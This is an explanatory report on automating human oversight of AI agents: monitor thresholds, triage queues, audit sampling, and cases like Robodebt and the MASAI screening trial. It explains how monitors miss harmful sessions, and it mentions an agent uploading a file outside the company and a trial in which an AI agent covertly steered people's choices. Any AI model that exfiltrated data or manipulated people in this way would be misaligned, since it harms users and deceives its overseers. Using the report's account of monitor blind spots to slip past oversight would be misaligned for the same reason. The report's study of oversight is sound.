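# Fixed and adaptive protocols for human oversight of AI when the oversight itself is automated

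## What an oversight protocol is and what changes when software runs it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of an interdisciplinary seminar, describes the aim of oversight as reducing risk to a sufficient degree. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. An organisation that uses one must assign people who have the competence, training and authority for the job and who can stop the system or override its output. An overseer is a person with the duty and authority to do this.

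To be effective, overseers need authority, enough knowledge of what the system is doing, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that oversight can fail for ordinary reasons, such as fatigue taking away self-control or bad working conditions wearing down motivation.

An oversight protocol is the set of rules for what gets checked, who checks it, when, and what happens next. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, these rules name the person who decides whether proposed work takes effect, for instance by merging code or contacting a customer. They list what a reviewer must establish before accepting the work, and where a case goes if the reviewer cannot settle it. They also include an estimate of how many cases will reach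 people, because an error rate alone doesn't show how much work to expect.

AI companies have already handed much of this to software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own disclosures. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI sessions a week on the most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, so a human looks at no more than one transcript in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions go to people for review. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI argues that this benefits privacy because people see only the sessions that look problematic.

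### One case in the queue

Suppose an overseer at a software company is responsible for its AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model that plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. One agent is assigned to speed up a nightly data job. Three hours in, it uploads a file to a server outside the company.

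The first step is triage, which means sorting cases to decide which ones a person examines and in what order. Here, monitoring software gives every session a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags those above 0.7. That cut-off is the threshold, meaning the score or set of criteria at which the protocol flags, blocks or escalates a case. The session scores 0.82, which puts it near the top of the queue.

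The transcript contains hundreds of commands, so other software reports in a one-paragraph summary that the agent sent a file to an outside server, against the rule on outside transfers. The overseer reads the summary and part of the transcript, then has to decide whether to dismiss the flag or stop the agent. The server turns out to belong to a contractor that the company hired last week, after the rule was written. The overseer is unsure whether the contract covers this file and escalates the case to the head of data security. Escalating a case means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise.

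In practice, some steps in this route take longer than others. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues recount, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

Ditz and colleagues diagram the arrangement with the overseer in the middle, connected to the AI system, the oversight software and a superior who receives reports and sends back instructions. Data from the AI system go to the overseer, who passes them on to the software for advice. The researchers remark that the data could just as well go straight to the software, which is right for their purpose of finding security holes. But the order matters a great deal for what the overseer can know. When the software receives the data first, as it does at Anthropic and OpenAI, the overseer starts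 with whatever the software has let through.

Oversight software can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful case that the protocol lets pass, and a false positive is a harmless case that it flags. Suppose 100 of a million weekly sessions are harmful, and the software flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand harmless sessions. The queue then holds about 1,090 cases, of which roughly 8% are harmful, and ten harmful sessions go unseen. A lower threshold would catch some of those ten but make the queue longer. Reviewers discover the false positives when they open the flagged cases and find nothing harmful. To find the false negatives, someone has to check an audit sample, which is a selection of cases that the protocol did not flag.

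### What can change, and who changes it

Next week the contractor's server will appear in twenty more sessions. A fixed protocol keeps the same rules and thresholds until someone formally replaces them, so under one the overseer gets twenty flags and dismisses them one by one.

There are several ways to spare the overseer this. In a pre-planned adaptation, the company writes down the trigger and size of a change in advance. For example, it may specify that if overseers dismiss more than 95 of 100 flags for outside transfers, the threshold for that category rises from 0.7 to 0.75. In an automatic adaptation, software changes the protocol by itself, from data. It may recalculate the threshold every night from the overseers' latest verdicts, and nobody has to choose or even see the new value. In a discretionary adjustment, people change the protocol on their own judgement, for example by deciding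 that the contractor's server is fine.

What they adjust also matters. An overseer who lets one upload through although the protocol says to block it has changed a single case. This kind of discretionary adjustment is an override, and if it was a mistake, one file is in the wrong place. An engineer who exempts the contractor's server has changed the rules, and if that was a mistake, every later upload to that server goes through, including any that an agent makes for bad reasons. A manager who tells the software to close all low-scoring transfer flags without showing them to anyone has changed the division of work between people and software. If that was a mistake, there may be nobody left looking at the kind of case that would reveal it.

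Discussions of keeping a human "in the loop" often leave this distinction unclear. A person who can override individual cases has real power, but only over the cases that reach them, and other people's rules determine which cases those are.

### How software locks in the assumptions of its first day

People can adapt a protocol in practice even when it is fixed on paper. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this in police officers, judges, teachers and other officials who apply general policy to individual people, whom he called street-level bureaucrats. A police officer who ignores drivers slightly over the limit has in effect raised the limit. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) use Lipsky's idea to explain why automated decisions so often look senseless in unusual cases. An official who meets a new kind of case considers the rule's purpose and adjusts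 the rule while deciding. Software applies the boundary it already has, and any correction comes after the decision. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this lag a "loop-and-a-half delay".

Their clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 against the removal of breastfeeding photos, the company made an exception for breastfeeding. Its moderators soon found photos that the exception did not clearly cover, such as those where the baby was not feeding, or where an older child or an adult was in the baby's place. The moderators debated each of these cases and worked out what to allow as they went. The image classifiers that Facebook later used removed photos based on a boundary they had learned in training.

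YouTube's software wrongly classed videos by transgender people as sexually explicit and cut off their advertising income, in some cases apparently because the title contained the word "transgender". It also let through violent clips made to look like children's cartoons. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would fix these errors, because what people talk about and what their words mean keep changing. In an oversight queue, this is called drift, meaning a change in the cases or in the AI system that makes an unchanged protocol less accurate.

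The locking-in happens in steps, which the example of the contractor's server illustrates. First, someone writes a rule for the cases they know about. The company had no contractors then, so an upload to an outside server meant a leak. Nobody wrote that assumption down because it was obvious.

Next, automation spreads the assumption to neighbouring steps. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this happening at the Dutch agency for student grants. Once computers printed the decisions from templates, the agency needed fixed categories of decision. Those categories determined which information an assessment required, so the agency also standardised how it collected information. The same thing can happen in a queue of agent sessions. Software that records verdicts needs a list of possible verdicts, the list shapes the summary, and the summary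 shapes what the monitoring software extracts. None of these has a field for a contract signed last week, so the contract is left out before anyone can consider it.

When a new kind of case arrives, the software applies the same rules it had on the first day. If a rule is wrong for such cases, the software repeats the mistake until somebody changes the rule, whereas a human overseer's misjudgement may affect only one case.

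Somebody has to notice an error before it can be corrected. A YouTube creator who loses income complains, and a Dutch student who gets too little can file an objection. A false negative in an oversight queue usually draws no complaint, because the agent that did the harm will not report it and the overseer never saw the session. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends checking samples of both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment and comparing human verdicts with the monitor's.

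In 2019, Alkhatib and Bernstein stated that their argument assumed software that needs feedback or retraining before it can change its criteria, and that things might improve if this stopped being true. The assumption no longer quite holds. A language model used as a monitor can read a written policy and reason about its purpose before giving a verdict. It might well consider whether the outside server belongs to a contractor. This shortens the delay in the single case, but the delay in the rule remains because the reasoning normally ends with the session. Unless someone edits the instructions or the system keeps a record of what it concluded, the monitor begins the next case from the same text.

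### Discretion moves to the designers

People still exercise judgement in an automated protocol, but they do so earlier and further from the case. Bovens and Zouridis trace this shift over three decades. Dutch student grant officials once knew their students personally and had wide latitude in what to award. By the early 1980s, they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without officials, and a person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Traffic fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, the law did not allow this and the collection agency had no means of doing it.

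Discretion now belonged to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into decision trees. They had to define vague terms and decide how one process fed into another, which meant making policy. An administrative court later rejected the way they had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into software.

In the queue of agent sessions, the equivalent person is whoever chose 0.7 and listed the risky actions. Pistillo and colleagues similarly point out that the classifiers companies use to block dangerous actions by agents stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions. The people whose agents are being overseen therefore have some of the discretion.

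Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large agencies handling routine cases, and they noted that if/then laws are much easier to program than laws that only name the interests to balance. Much of AI oversight relies on rules that are similarly hard to program. "Flag attempts to weaken safeguards" is closer to a goal than to a condition, so designers have more discretion when they translate it into software than when they translate a speed limit.

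The old arrangement had its own faults. The Dutch officials decided that a girl should get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head turned down students for arriving by car. Software put an end to such decisions, but Bovens and Zouridis fear that its rigidity creates a new arbitrariness by ignoring the circumstances of the case.

An obvious remedy is to let software do the routine work and have a person confirm the result. Automation bias weakens it. This is the tendency to favour the suggestions of an automated system and to overlook contrary information, even when that information is correct. Overseers may miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow a recommendation that is wrong. (Approval fatigue, where people wave requests through because there are so many, and loss of skill through lack of practice are separate problems,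 though they make this one worse.)

Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch finding, by Groothuis and Svensson, that legal decisions improved strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most of the errors came where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis wonder whether the half-automated office might be the worst of the three arrangements they describe. More recently, Pistillo and colleagues mention a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. The agent's influence depends on how often people would have chosen that option anyway, but the result gives little reason to assume that a decision approved by a person always reflects that person's own judgement.

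### Two ways to fail

Safety research on human work gives a reason for caution about making protocols as adaptive as possible. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, it is a resource that skilled people fit to circumstances its writers could not foresee. Accidents support both views, because they can happen when people depart from a procedure that fit the situation and when they follow one that no longer does.

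Dekker's main case is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Neither pilot knew at the time how badly the aircraft was damaged, or whether skipping steps would let them land. Following the checklists looks like the mistake in hindsight, but a hasty landing that went wrong would have looked like one too.

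There is also evidence for following procedures strictly. A study for an aircraft manufacturer cited pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that this proves little, since safe operations may contain just as many deviations and nobody investigates those. This is a good objection, and it also applies to stories in which deviating from procedure prevented an accident. To learn whether deviations help, one would have to count them in uneventful cases too.

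More pressure to comply makes people require stronger evidence before they adapt, so they more often adapt too late. More leeway without more skill leads to more failed adaptations. Dekker concludes that raising or lowering the threshold for adapting does not solve the problem. He recommends that organisations study the gap between written procedure and actual practice, and train people to judge when to depart from the procedure.

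Automating a protocol changes how it is likely to fail. A fixed protocol run by software keeps applying its rules indefinitely, whether they are good or bad. Automatic adaptation can fail by changing a rule that should have stayed the same. If overseers dismiss twenty flagged uploads to the contractor's server, software that learns from their verdicts may raise the threshold for all outside transfers and miss the next real leak. How well a pre-planned adaptation works depends on how accurately its author predicted what would change.

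Human adjustment isn't necessarily better either. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) compared an AI agent with six clinicians who sorted readings from patients monitored at home. The share of cases classed as emergencies ranged from 0.8% to 16.0% depending on the clinician. When clinicians saw the same case again, they repeated their verdict 75.8% of the time on average, and the least consistent clinician did so 55% of the time. The set-up may explain part of this variation, because the clinicians judged isolated readings with ready-made summaries, while the agent could look up more of the patient's history. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. Still, if overseers of AI agents vary by a similar amount, some of what looks like sensitivity to the individual case is due to differences between overseers.

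The terms "fixed" and "adaptive" describe how a protocol's rules change, not whether the changes are good. That depends on how fast the cases change, how soon someone notices an error, and how good the judgment is of the person or software adjusting the rules. For the queues at AI companies, little is known about how good the human judgment is. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted failures in real agent sessions to measure what automated monitors miss, but nobody has published the same test for the people who review the flags.

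## Listing what human overseers adjust before automating their work

A manual for overseers lists the steps, the thresholds and whom to call, but overseers usually also do things that nobody wrote down. For example, one overseer might call a colleague before dismissing a certain kind of flag, and another might read one team's cases more closely because its agents have caused trouble before. Software built from the manual leaves these habits out, and because no document records them, nobody may notice they are missing.

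Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people coordinate through shared objects when they make decisions. Air traffic controllers, for example, use radar screens and flight strips, which are slips showing each flight's details. Automating one task can therefore disrupt how people divide the work, even if the software does that task well.

Some of the overseers' unwritten habits should be dropped. Dutch officials, for example, gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew, a criterion that appeared in no rule. Listing such adjustments lets designers choose which to keep, instead of unintentionally removing all of them by building from the manual alone.

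### Making the list

Someone who will help build the software first sits with several overseers while they handle real cases, including dull ones. Watching several matters because people doing the same job can differ widely, as the six clinicians who sorted patients' readings did. Interviews alone will miss a good deal, because people forget to mention what they do without thinking. They may also keep quiet about shortcuts that could get them into trouble, so the observer should have no part in their appraisals.

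The observer then compares these notes with the manual and marks each place where they differ. An overseer might skip a step, add one, or read a rule more loosely than its wording allows.

The observer asks what each departure protects against and, preferably, for a recent case in which it made a difference. Some overseers won't know. The habit may be left over from an older system, or it may guard against something that happened before they joined, so it is worth asking the longest-serving person before dropping it.

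Finally, the observer writes down the assumption that would be built into the software if it ran without the adjustment, and what someone would see if that assumption were false. The table does this for an invented desk where overseers review AI agents' sessions at the software company from the earlier example.

| Step | Tacit adjustment | Assumption the software would fix | Sign that it has failed |
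|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Overseers open sessions from newly installed agents even when the score is low | The risk score is as reliable for new agents as for old ones | Audit samples contain more missed harm from agents under a month old |
| Reading the summary | They open the full transcript whenever a file has left the company | The summary includes everything that matters about a transfer | A second reader with the full transcript reaches a different verdict |
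| Checking the server | They ask the purchasing department about unfamiliar company names | The list of approved servers is up to date | Purchasing has signed contracts with firms that are not on the list |
| Approving an action | They hold risky requests that arrive late on Friday until Monday | Someone is always available to undo a mistake | Mistakes made at weekends take longer to reverse |
| Escalation | They telephone if an email gets no reply within an hour | The person receiving the case reads it promptly | Escalated cases stay unopened for more than an hour |

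The last column is the hardest to fill in, because many convenient measures give the same result whether or not the assumption holds. One example appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That could mean the recommendations were good, or that the officers had stopped questioning them.

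A planted error distinguishes between these much better. The EDPS describes X-ray checkpoint software that inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. If screeners keep missing the fakes, that is evidence they aren't paying attention. The same method would work for several rows of the table.

The company also needs someone to look for each sign who knows what to do when it appears. Otherwise, the company may list a sign and still miss it or fail to act on it.

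Watching overseers reveals only the assumptions that have already caused trouble, because overseers adjust their work in response to problems they have already met. At the company in the example, nobody would have seen an adjustment for contractors' servers before the first contractor arrived. The observer therefore also has to read the written rules and identify the assumptions about cases that each one relies on, which is slower than watching and depends more on imagination.

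### What Robodebt removed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation automates part of its staff's work and leaves out the part that made it safe. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the figures the tax office gets from employers may cover a whole year. For some years, the Department of Human Services compared these figures with what recipients had declared and used the discrepancies to select about 20,000 files a year for review.

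A compliance officer then checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these enquiries.

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, removed most of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes how the department sent recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it. If they did not reply or could not explain the discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. It did the same when recipients confirmed the total, without warning them of the consequences.

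Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income for the other half. The year's earnings come to A$13,000. If the employer reported that total as covering the whole year, averaging it gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The student then appears to have hidden A$500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit.

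Two assumptions replaced the officer's enquiry. The first was that people earn the same amount every fortnight unless they can show otherwise, and the second was that people who do not reply have nothing to correct.

The staff who developed the idea believed they were continuing an old practice. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), two of them said their department had "always" used averaging to calculate debts. Officers had used it before, but seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement, and alongside other information suggesting that the result would be reliable. A description of the method would include the averaging calculation but could easily omit the conversation with the recipient, which told the officer whether averaging made sense.

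### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came in 2014, before the scheme began. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In the same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed.

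The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet ministers did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In pilots that year, about 60% of roughly 2,600 recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget proposal had assumed. Staff drafted a brief about the pilots for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going forward.

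Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem in her own cases. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She also went to more senior managers, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017, after warning that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people.

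By then the public had noticed too. The online version had fully launched in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded, after officials had misled him, that its rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled the partner department in 2015, that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

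A tribunal decided in March 2017 that averaged income was not enough evidence for a debt. When it set debts aside for this reason, the department corrected those cases but otherwise carried on as before. An outside law firm gave similar advice in August 2018, but the Department of Social Services left it in draft and did not act on it. In November 2019, about five years after the first legal advice, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. Its Solicitor-General had advised that such figures could not establish a debt without further evidence.

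The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Commission put the net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and died by suicide, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

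### Would people have applied the same rule?

One might object that this was simply an unlawful rule, which officials could have applied by hand with the same results. They did so in the first version of Robodebt, a manual programme in which staff raised debts from averaged income. The department's use of averaging rose dramatically while staff were still doing the work.

In early 2017, the responsible minister put a manual step back into the process, so that staff had to act before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people it covered. Averaging continued over the next three financial years, at a rate of between about 52% and 66% of debt calculations. These percentages may not have the same base, but they make it hard to argue that a person in the process would have been enough. IDM's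 *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", although the scheme did have one for part of its life.

But the rule and the missing enquiry, which the objection treats as separate causes, are hard to separate. The Commission accepted averaging as legitimate where other evidence, such as the recipient's confirmation of regular pay, showed that it matched the person's real income. Officers used to look for that evidence, and averaging became a bad rule once they no longer did.

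Automation also increased the scale, from about 20,000 files reviewed a year to about 20,000 letters sent a week. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken more than 43 years to review at the old rate. More staff could have sped this up, as they did to some extent in the manual programme, but the predicted savings depended on involving almost no staff.

There is some evidence that the 2017 changes helped. About 20% of the people who received letters in the second half of 2016 ended up without a debt, compared with about 48% under the revised version. The manual step may explain part of the increase, but the department changed other things at the same time, so nobody can say how much.

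Most of the people who would have questioned the rule were still there. Taylor objected from inside the department, and lawyers, tribunal members and welfare organisations objected too. But compliance officers could no longer correct a case themselves. Under the old routine, an officer who doubted a figure could ask the employer, whereas Taylor had to persuade her superiors to change the process. According to SBS, a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that the department's culture discouraged critical discussion, and that people often saw criticism as delaying government policy.

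The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each cause contributed, but it suggests that the wrong debts came mainly from applying averaging without an enquiry, and that automation explains much of why there were so many. It also suggests that the scheme lasted as long as it did because senior people ignored or concealed the objections. More staff in the process would probably not have changed that.

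Two observations contradicted Robodebt's main assumptions before the online launch: the 95% of differing debts and the 60% of people who did not respond. Writing them down next to the assumptions would have made them harder to overlook, but some officials already knew about them. The list of assumptions would therefore also have needed an owner outside the project with the authority to stop the launch.

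### Templates for specifying oversight

Gaube and colleagues provide a detailed form for documenting how people oversee an AI system. One half describes the task: what the AI system does, who works with it, and in what organisation. The other half describes the oversight's own goals, tools, staff and procedures. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three levels of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct a single AI report in real time, a system designer may look for drift across many reports, and a compliance officer may require retraining based on patients' reports.

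At every level, overseers repeat the same loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening, and watching what happens next. The form covers which signals they receive and how often, how they interpret them, whether they decide by fixed rules or by judgement, and which interventions are available.

The researchers tried the form on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers filled in the forms themselves and did not measure whether using them improved oversight.

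The "decide" part of the form is its weak point for someone who wants to automate the overseer's work. In the hiring example, software scores recorded interviews and may misjudge applicants whose audio is poor or whose first language is not English. The form lists what the hiring manager should check, such as errors in the transcript. Under decisions, overseers are to rely on their training, duties and discretion. A designer would learn which signals the manager looks at, but not how bad a transcript has to be before the manager ignores the score. Users may add fields to the form, and the obvious ones to add are the overseers' departures from the manual and the observation that would refute each assumption.

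The EDPS guidance comes closer to a list of assumptions. It describes twelve common beliefs about human oversight that are often wrong, such as the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, and gives an example for each.

One of its cases shows how much actual work can differ from the official procedure, even when that procedure still includes a human step. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too many clients and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Anyone automating the advisers' work from the official procedure, or from a log showing few corrections, might conclude that the algorithm rarely needed correcting.

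The EDPS also discusses Robodebt as an example of overseers with the wrong intentions. It says employees were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but performance targets led many to process them without proper review. According to the Commission, however, the department designed the online version to keep staff out of most cases, so the EDPS explanation seems to fit the manual stages of the scheme more closely. Better training and incentives can only remedy the problem where people are involved in the process.

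The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which amount to parts of an assumption list. It said the welfare agency should consult frontline staff while designing new programmes and respond to what they report afterwards. It also said departments should document the basis for the assumptions in their savings proposals, including the sources of the data, and make automated rules available to independent experts.

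The Commission's most concrete recommendation of this kind concerns a marker on a recipient's file showing that the person may need extra help. The Commission wants the agency to remove any feature that lets this marker expire automatically, because setting an expiry date means assuming that the person's difficulties will be over by then. Staff should contact the recipient first, and remove the marker only when the recipient or other evidence confirms that the difficulty has ended.

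## Automating triage: choosing which cases a person sees

Triage is usually the first part of oversight that software takes over, because no team can read every session. Which sessions people see then depends on the monitor's scores, the threshold, and how many flags the reviewers have time to read.

Suppose the software company from the earlier example now runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive about 218 flags a day, 18 for harmful sessions and about 200 for harmless ones. The monitor misses the other 2 harmful sessions.

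### Score, threshold and capacity

If each flag takes ten minutes to check, 218 flags take about 36 hours, which is more than five people can do in a seven-hour day. Two reviewers can check 84 in a day. If they take the flags in random order, they will find about 7 of the 18 harmful sessions among the 218, so the company learns of only about a third of the harm even though the monitor detects 90% of it.

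Reviewers can do better by starting with the highest scores. If the harmful sessions cluster at the top, the first 84 flags may include nearly all of them. This only works if the score accurately ranks the flagged sessions against each other, which is different from separating them from unflagged ones.

The company can also match the number of flags to what its staff can review. It can raise the threshold until about 84 sessions a day exceed it, or set a quota and send reviewers the 84 highest-scoring sessions, whatever their scores. The two methods produce much the same queue on an ordinary day, but they differ if a faulty update makes 200 more sessions harmful. With a fixed threshold, the queue grows sharply and the reviewers notice. Under a quota they still receive 84 flags, and the score a session needs to reach them rises without anyone deciding to raise it.

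(The same trade-off applies to software that blocks an agent's actions before they happen, except that there a false positive stops the work instead of lengthening a queue.)

### Why the protocol hides its own misses

Reviewers give verdicts only on the sessions they open, so even with enough staff to read every flagged session, the company has no verdict on the other 9,782. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as evaluating a system with data collected under the same decision process that one hopes to improve.

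*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court wants to predict who will miss their trial if released, but it can observe this only for people whom judges released. Medical researchers have long known of a related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients flagged by a preliminary test, they rarely discover whom the preliminary test missed, so that test looks more sensitive than it is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation and financial auditing among the other fields where the problem occurs.

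The effect is extreme in the company's queue. The monitor flags all 18 harmful sessions that the company knows of each day, so its detection rate on known cases is 100%. If the monitor got worse and caught only 10, the company would know of only 10, and the rate would still be 100%.

Statistical methods can sometimes correct for uneven checking, such as by giving extra weight to kinds of case that people rarely checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the records include everything that influenced the decision. One reason is that weighting needs at least a few checked cases of every kind, a condition statisticians call overlap, and a strict threshold leaves no checked cases below it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic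 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also assumes overlap to get exact estimates. It discusses a further difficulty when people select the cases, which is that a judge may react to something the records don't contain. Software that selects by score alone avoids that difficulty.

Retraining can make the monitor worse at catching the kinds of harmful sessions it already misses. If the company trains the next version on reviewers' verdicts and counts every unflagged session as harmless, the harmful sessions that the monitor missed are labelled harmless in the training data.

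The company has one advantage over the court. Someone can still read the transcripts of unflagged sessions, whereas nobody can find out what a detained person would have done if released.

### Drift that barely changes the number of flags

Suppose the agents get a new underlying model, and the monitor flags only half of the harmful sessions. The table compares this with the original situation and with one in which the monitor works as before but the agents do less harm. In all three cases, reviewers read every flagged session, and someone also checks 100 randomly chosen unflagged sessions a day.

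| Per day | Original situation | Detection falls to 50% | Harmful sessions fall to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| False flags | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total flags | 218 | 210 | 210 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Average wait for the audit to find a miss | 49 days | 10 days | 89 days |

Misses have risen fivefold in the middle column, but the number of flags has fallen by only 8. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 14 in either direction. A monthly average would be steadier, but a rise in the false-flag rate from 2% to 2.08% would cancel the drop.

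The share of flags that turn out to be right is more informative. It falls from about 8% to 5%, and the reviewers may well notice that they find less. But they would notice the same thing if the agents had become safer, as in the last column, and a manager who wants good news will tend to prefer that explanation. The two explanations differ only in the number of misses, so someone has to look at sessions that the monitor did not flag.

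### What an audit sample can find

After the drift, about one unflagged session in 980 is harmful, so checking 100 unflagged sessions a day finds a harmful one every ten days on average. The chance of finding none in the first ten days is still 36%, and about 100 harmful sessions go through in that time.

A month of audits that finds no harm does not rule out that the monitor has drifted. If the audits cover 3,000 sessions, a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size, which gives 0.1% as the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. At that rate, the monitor would miss about 10 harmful sessions a day, as many as the drifted monitor does. Checking 1,000 unflagged sessions a day would then find about one miss a day, but it would take more than four times as much work as reading all the flags.

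The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises harm whenever they see it. But an auditor who knows that a session comes from the audit expects it to be harmless and may read it less carefully. The company can reduce this problem by mixing audit sessions into the ordinary queue and hiding the scores.

A different monitor could also read all the unflagged sessions and send suspicious ones to a person. This covers far more sessions, but it doesn't help with harm that both monitors miss.

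### Looking just below the threshold

An auditor who can read only 100 sessions a day will find more misses by choosing sessions that were nearly flagged. Suppose 500 of a day's unflagged sessions score between 0.6 and 0.7, and 4 of the day's 10 misses are among them. The other 6 are among the remaining 9,290. Auditing 100 of the 500 high-scoring sessions each day would find about eight misses every ten days, compared with about one if the auditor chose from all the unflagged sessions at random.

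Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch 4 more harmful sessions and raise about 500 more flags a day. The company can decide whether to lower it by weighing the harm prevented against the cost of the extra reviewers.

But the auditor would never see the other 6, which may be the more worrying ones. A harmful session that scores 0.65 probably resembles something the monitor was built to detect, whereas one that scores 0.1 may be of a kind it does not detect at all, and lowering the threshold a little would not catch it. If a new kind of harm always scores close to zero, tests near the threshold will keep giving the same reassuring result while that harm becomes more common.

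The company can split the sample between sessions near the threshold and the rest. With 50 audits in each group, it would find a miss near the threshold about every two and a half days and one elsewhere about once a month. To estimate the total number of misses, it has to weight each one it finds by the number of sessions that each audit represents, which is 10 near the threshold and about 186 elsewhere. An unweighted count would make it seem that nearly all misses lie near the threshold.

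### A fixed rule that worked in breast screening

Figures for the whole range of scores are rare because collecting them requires someone to check cases that the software rates as safe. A Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), included such checks.

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this routine or to a version in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Under a rule that stayed the same throughout the trial, scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one.

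The main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the new method did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers and the usual routine found 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

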